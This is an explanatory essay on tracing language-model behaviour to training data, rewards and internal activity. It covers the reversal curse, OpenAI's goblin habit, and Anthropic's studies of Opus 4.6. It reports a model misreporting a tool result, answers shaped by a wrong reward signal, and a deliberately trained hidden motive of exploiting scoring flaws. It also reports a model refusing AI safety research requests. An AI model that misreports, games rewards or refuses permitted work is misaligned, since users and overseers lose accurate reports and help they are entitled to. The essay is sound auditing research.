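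This supports Wang and Sun's complaint that new objectives avoid the problem. But the measurements are taken just before the network answers, and the two questions have different answers, so we would expect some distance between them even if the network had stored the fact only once. The classifier was also limited to detecting linear patterns, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Runs that reach different solutions

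Sometimes neither the data nor the architecture determines which error a network will make, and Biderman and colleagues review several experiments on this. Qin and colleagues varied the complexity of the sentences in the training data and found that it determined whether models learned grammatical rules or shortcuts. Other studies suggest that when a model is close to acquiring an ability, runs with different seeds fall into distinct groups that generalise differently. Li and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and found that particular attention patterns correlated with particular behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

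This is compatible with the high correlations between seeds that Michaelov and colleagues found, because two networks can agree on ordinary text and disagree on the rare inputs that reveal what each has learned. The word-overlap shortcut in MultiNLI gave the right answer for about 89% of the training examples where it applied. A network that followed the shortcut and one that followed the grammar would agree on all of those examples and disagree whenever the shortcut failed.

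Suppose 30 of 100 runs on the same data learn a shortcut. The data can explain why the shortcut was available, and perhaps why about 30% of the runs learned it. It can't explain why run 17 learned it and run 18 didn't, unless the order of the examples caused the difference. Otherwise, explaining the difference would require knowing the starting weights or following both runs through training. Examining the finished networks could show which solution each one reached.

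Training settings can matter as much as the seed. Ma and colleagues varied weight decay, a setting that pulls weights toward zero during training, but kept the data and architecture the same. Average accuracy on reversed questions was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. They used 0.30 in their main experiments, so the 50% success rate is a favourable estimate. Someone who tried only 0.15 might have concluded that the identity sentences barely work.

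### From word counts to structure inside the network

So far, the data and the network's internals have appeared as rival or complementary causes. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how one might lead to the other. They began with relations such as the one between musicians and their instruments. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it turns its internal activity for "Miles Davis", s, into the activity from which it produces "trumpet", o. This involves many layers, but for some relations a single linear formula approximates it for nearly every musician:

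o ≈ Ws + b

The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation. To test the formula, they used it to edit the activity for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. They call the success rate causality and treat a relation as almost perfectly linear when this rate exceeds 0.9.

They then counted how often the subjects and objects of each relation appeared together in the training text. Average causality passed 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whose snapshots the researchers could examine, it didn't matter whether a relation reached its threshold early or late in training. These counts had a correlation of 0.82 with causality.

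These thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they don't show that a particular fact becomes linear after its thousandth appearance. Models can also recall facts without such a formula. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few examples, although causality was only 44% and the pairs appeared together about 21 times on average. The researchers observed the frequencies without changing them. Training models with more or fewer mentions of a relation would show whether frequency itself produces the linear structure.

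Merullo and colleagues also trained a random forest to estimate from these internal measurements how often a term occurred in the training text. When they tested the forest on relations left out of its training, about 70% of its estimates for objects, such as "trumpet", were within a factor of ten of the true count for OLMo-7B. The average error was still a factor of about eight.

They also trained the forest on one model and applied it to another, as an outsider might do with a model whose training data is secret:

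| Estimate | Internal measurements | Probabilities and accuracy only | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Objects, OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject–object pairs, GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject–object pairs, OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The internal measurements clearly helped with objects in GPT-J. They added much less for OLMo, where estimates for pairs were hardly better than guessing the average. Individual estimates could also be far off. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the forest estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's, although the answer is the same.

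### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues propose a three-step standard for all such work. Researchers should first be able to predict a property of a model before its training ends, and preferably before it begins. Developers can already forecast the average loss from a model's size and the available computation. The second step is to notice when training is going wrong and redirect it, for example by changing the data before a model memorises private text. The third is to design a training procedure that reliably produces a chosen property.

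Design is the hardest. Suppose developers want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they occur in real life. Giving the training images the same proportions isn't enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that achieves this. They also warn that success would not prove understanding, because developers could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good procedure by trying thousands of them, without knowing why either works.

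By this standard, the reversal curse is fairly well understood in small experiments, where researchers can predict it from the order of the text and remove it by changing that order. The results on real celebrities show that they are still far from designing a large model without it. Merullo and colleagues' thresholds are a prediction that nobody has yet tested by intervening.

Biderman and colleagues' main criticism is that researchers who study finished models can mistake an accident for a mechanism. Neurons that respond to a single class of image once seemed a promising way to understand how networks work, but later research found that they could harm performance and were left over from early training. More worryingly, sparse autoencoders and some other methods give plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An explanation of a trained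 network is more convincing if the same method fails to produce one for an untrained network.

There are still good reasons to study finished models. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge the argument that people need protection from harmful behaviour now and can't wait for a theory of training. Retraining a large model is also expensive, and outsiders often receive only its weights. If different runs on the same data reach different solutions, someone has to examine the model in use to find out which solution it reached. A finished model can also provide information about training text that its developer may never release, as in Merullo and colleagues' frequency estimates.

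## How OpenAI and Anthropic traced odd behaviour in their models

Outsiders can usually only estimate what is in a commercial model's training data, but its developer can search the data, check the rewards and examine the network's internal activity. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of how they used this access to explain odd behaviour in their models. The companies chose which cases and figures to publish, and outsiders can't check most of them.

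### Why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1 if not earlier, increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, and no drop in test scores pointed to a particular change in training.

OpenAI began investigating after users complained that GPT-5.1, launched in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. The team checked the model's answers for verbal tics, and included "goblin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. It did not find this very alarming, since even a large relative rise in a rare word can mean few mentions.

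The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI compared different settings. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which gave the model instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The ratio between its rate per response and the rate elsewhere was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

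This subset differs unusually clearly from the rest, and OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the count doesn't explain why the subset differs so much. The instructions encouraged whimsical language, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games.

OpenAI then examined the rewards it had used in reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to responses with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. We would expect about half if the words had no effect on the score.

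Comparing responses to the same task rules out the possibility that creatures came up more often in high-scoring tasks. However, a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was designed to favour playfulness. OpenAI could separate the effect of the word from the effect of playfulness by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same response and scoring it again. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was.

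### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins also became more common without them. OpenAI tracked both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions doubled from 2 to 4 per 100 responses with the instructions, they might also have doubled from 2 to 4 per 10,000 responses without them.

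OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. This is plausible because the same weights produce the responses in both settings, so an update that makes "goblin" more probable after one set of instructions can make it more probable after others. But the two rates would also rise together if some other part of training favoured mentions of creatures in both settings. Retraining the model without the Nerdy reward would show which explanation is right, but OpenAI doesn't report having done this.

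OpenAI also proposes a feedback loop. Developers often reuse a model's own responses in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. If those examples mention goblins more than usual, the next model will too, and some of its responses may become examples for later training. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search did not measure how much these examples contributed to GPT-5.5's behaviour.

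OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then used the words less often. This drop is weak evidence that the training reward caused the habit. If Nerdy responses contained two thirds of the mentions of "goblin", replacing those responses with ordinary ones should remove most of those mentions even if the reward had played no part.

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, so that personality's instructions can't be the whole explanation. The feedback loop would produce such a rise, but the two models may also differ in other ways that affect word choice.

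OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so in Codex it gave the model an instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5 and gives no results for a model trained after these changes. Even if such a model stopped mentioning goblins, the result would not show whether the reward or the data mattered more, because OpenAI changed both together. Xiao and Aranguri had stronger evidence about OLMo 2 because they retrained it after each change to its data.

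### Turning internal activity into words

OpenAI reports no analysis of the network's internals in the goblin case. Anthropic relied heavily on such analysis in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic used three methods.

One tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into features, as in Ferrando and colleagues' work on known entities. Anthropic trained it on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Another tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence each other and ultimately the model's output. The graph does not identify training examples, despite its name.

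The third method was the activation oracle, a copy of the model that Anthropic fine-tuned to describe internal activity in plain English. Given the activity at the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the oracle predicted a punchline about rabbits, although the text had not mentioned a rabbit.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how they trained the describing model used in the Opus 4.6 investigation. One network turns internal activity h into a written description, and a second network turns the description back into activity ĥ. Training reduces the average of

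‖h − ĥ‖²

so the description has to contain enough information to reconstruct the activity. The reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variation in the original activity.

This objective doesn't require every statement in a description to be true. One description of the carrot line quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

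They also tested whether they could use a description to change the model's behaviour. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description, converted both versions into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the output, though not precisely enough to control it.

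### English questions with Russian answers

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote that they were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

The model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka", the seemingly obvious trigger, to "champagne". The activation oracle already described the text as Russian at the word "next", before "vodka" appeared, and a feature associated with Russia and Moscow became active at the same point.

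The investigators then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the oracle's descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model wrote any of it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. If the oracle had been naming languages at random, the others should have appeared about as often.

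Because the signs came so early, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated foreign prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the responses in the original language. Training on such pairs would teach a model to look for slight traces of translation in an English prompt and to answer in the language the prompt seemed to come from. The researchers later found such pairs in the training data.

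Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this data as the cause, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say only that it corroborated their hypothesis. The more cautious claim is better supported, because their account ends with the discovery of the data and does not include retraining a model without it. Still, they predicted an unusual fault before they found it, which is much better evidence than an explanation made up after seeing the data.

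### A tool result that the model changed

In another test, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that ran code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

Features related to deception were active in the conversation, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was misreporting the tool's result on purpose. The attribution graph suggested a simpler explanation. The model had already worked out the answer while reading the question, which activated a feature for numbers ending in 91. The tool's result activated a feature for numbers ending in 92. Both influenced the model's reply, but the earlier calculation had the stronger effect.

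The deception features became active only after the model had written 491. At that point, the activation oracle described a deceptive response. When Anthropic had the model continue the conversation as the user, the model wrote questions such as "are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concludes that the model registered the discrepancy after answering and had not planned to deceive.

The timing is good evidence for this conclusion, but a sparse autoencoder can miss features, so a deception feature could have been present before the answer without being detected. A more direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature and see whether the model reports 492.

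Anthropic's case study does not explain the behaviour from training data. One possible explanation is that tools nearly always return correct results in training. Reporting the tool's result and reporting the right answer would then receive the same reward, so training would do little to teach the model the difference. Researchers could test this by adding training examples with faulty tools and rewarding accurate reports of what the tools returned.

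### Computing 24 and writing 48

Anthropic found what it calls "answer thrashing" in transcripts of Opus 4.6's training. On a problem about the area of a triangle, the model repeatedly worked out that the answer was 24 and then wrote 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident" and described a demon as the cause, but still gave 48 as its final answer.

The answer used to score this problem during training was wrong, so the model earned more reward for writing 48 than for writing the correct answer. Each reward for 48 made the model more likely to give that answer to this problem, while training on other problems presumably made it better at calculating the correct one. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems whose scoring answers were wrong.

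The internal evidence is consistent with this. An attribution graph traced the answer back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem. From the model's activations at one word of the problem, the activation oracle described a classic geometry question whose standard answer was 48. As in *Reason to Rote*, a memorised answer seems to have overridden a working procedure.

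Anthropic also found features for panic and frustration in some of these transcripts. These features don't help explain the wrong answer, since the panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress.

To show that wrong scoring answers cause thrashing, one would also need to know how often such answers occur without thrashing, and how often thrashing occurs without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company did not release to the public, partly answers the second question. Mythos Preview sometimes thrashed over variable names in code, where no wrong scoring answer was involved. Anthropic now thinks the broader cause is memorisation of sequences, with wrong scoring answers as one example.

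Thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70% less often than for Opus 4.6. That implies a rate of about 0.03% for the earlier model. Anthropic doesn't attribute the drop to any particular change in its discussion of thrashing, though correcting the answers used for scoring would be an obvious remedy.

### What each kind of evidence contributed

| Behaviour | Training data and rewards | Internal activity | Remedy described with the case |
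|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | A reward favoured creature words, which also appeared in later training data | No analysis reported | Removed the reward, filtered the data and added an instruction |
| Language switching | Translated prompts had untranslated responses | The answer's language was represented early | None |
| Changed tool result | No evidence reported | An earlier calculation outweighed the tool's result | None |
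| Answer thrashing | Wrong answers often earned more reward | The wrong answer was active while the model read the problem | None |

The only remedies in the table came from examining data and rewards. Mentions of goblins are unusually easy to find this way, because an investigator can search for the word in responses, rewards and training examples without knowing anything about the network. These results therefore don't show that the approach is always better.

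Anthropic could also have found the faulty translations without internal methods, with a program that flagged every example whose prompt and response were in different languages. The program would have flagged many legitimate examples too, such as requests for a translation, and someone would first have had to think of running it. The investigators had a reason to look for this fault because they had read the model's internal activity.

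Internal evidence was harder to replace for the changed tool result. Anthropic could not tell from the output alone whether it came from a planned deception or an interfering calculation, because either could produce exactly the same sentence. However, the attribution graph covers only one example, and, as with other proposed circuits, it is unclear whether it explains the model's other errors.

Training data attribution is another way to find a cause when nobody knows what to search for. Mythos Preview often gave hedged answers about its own experiences, such as "I genuinely don't know what I am". Anthropic traced these answers with influence functions, which often retrieved training data about uncertainty over whether models are conscious. The company found this unsurprising, because the document that sets out Claude's intended character includes the same uncertainty and is used in its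 training. Other kinds of data also ranked highly, which suggests that the model was not simply repeating a memorised script.

### What outsiders could have established

Outsiders could have discovered much of the goblin habit, and some users noticed it. They could have sent the same questions to GPT-5.1 and its predecessor, or to ChatGPT with and without the Nerdy personality, and counted mentions of creatures in the answers. With enough questions, this would have shown that the personality mattered, without the results being affected by differences in what users ask. OpenAI also published a command that removes the anti-goblin instruction from Codex, so users can measure its effect. But outsiders could not have seen how the reward scored goblins or how often goblins appeared in the fine-tuning data.

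They could also have tested part of the explanation for the changed tool result. If the model's earlier calculation interferes with its report, Opus 4.6 should report a faulty result accurately when the problem is too hard for it to solve while reading. Anyone could test this by making a tool return faulty results and varying the difficulty of the problems. The test would show whether the model's own answer affects its report, but not whether the model was planning to mislead the user.

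The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Opus 4.6 before release, made a similar comparison to study another fault, refusing to help with AI safety research. It found that the model refused 26% of these requests, down from about 60% for two earlier Claude models. The model refused the same tasks less often when the stated purpose was general research, so the institute could link the refusals to the wording of the request without seeing the training data.

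Outsiders can sometimes recognise the likely source of an error when that source is public. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally claimed to have instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company, to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. The company comes from a 2024 research paper on how models behave when they disagree with their training. Claude Opus 4 had made similar claims, and Anthropic believes it did so because its training data included transcripts released with the paper. A reader who knew the paper could have guessed this, but only Anthropic could check that the transcripts were in the data.

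Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how much worse an investigator does without the training data. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive of exploiting supposed flaws in the systems that score a model's responses. The model learned of these flaws from an invented academic study in its training text, which led to odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent then had to find the motive behind the habits.

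Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts when it could read descriptions of the model's internal activity, and in less than 3% when it had only other tools. When it could search the pretraining text, which included the invented study, it often found the relevant documents almost immediately. It did worse when it could also search the data from later training, because it spent most of its time searching that later data.

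Outsiders can't read the activity in Claude or GPT-5.5 because they don't have access to the weights. Answer thrashing would have been even harder for them to investigate, because Anthropic saw it in training transcripts but not in ordinary trial use. Without the company's account, outsiders would probably not have known about it.
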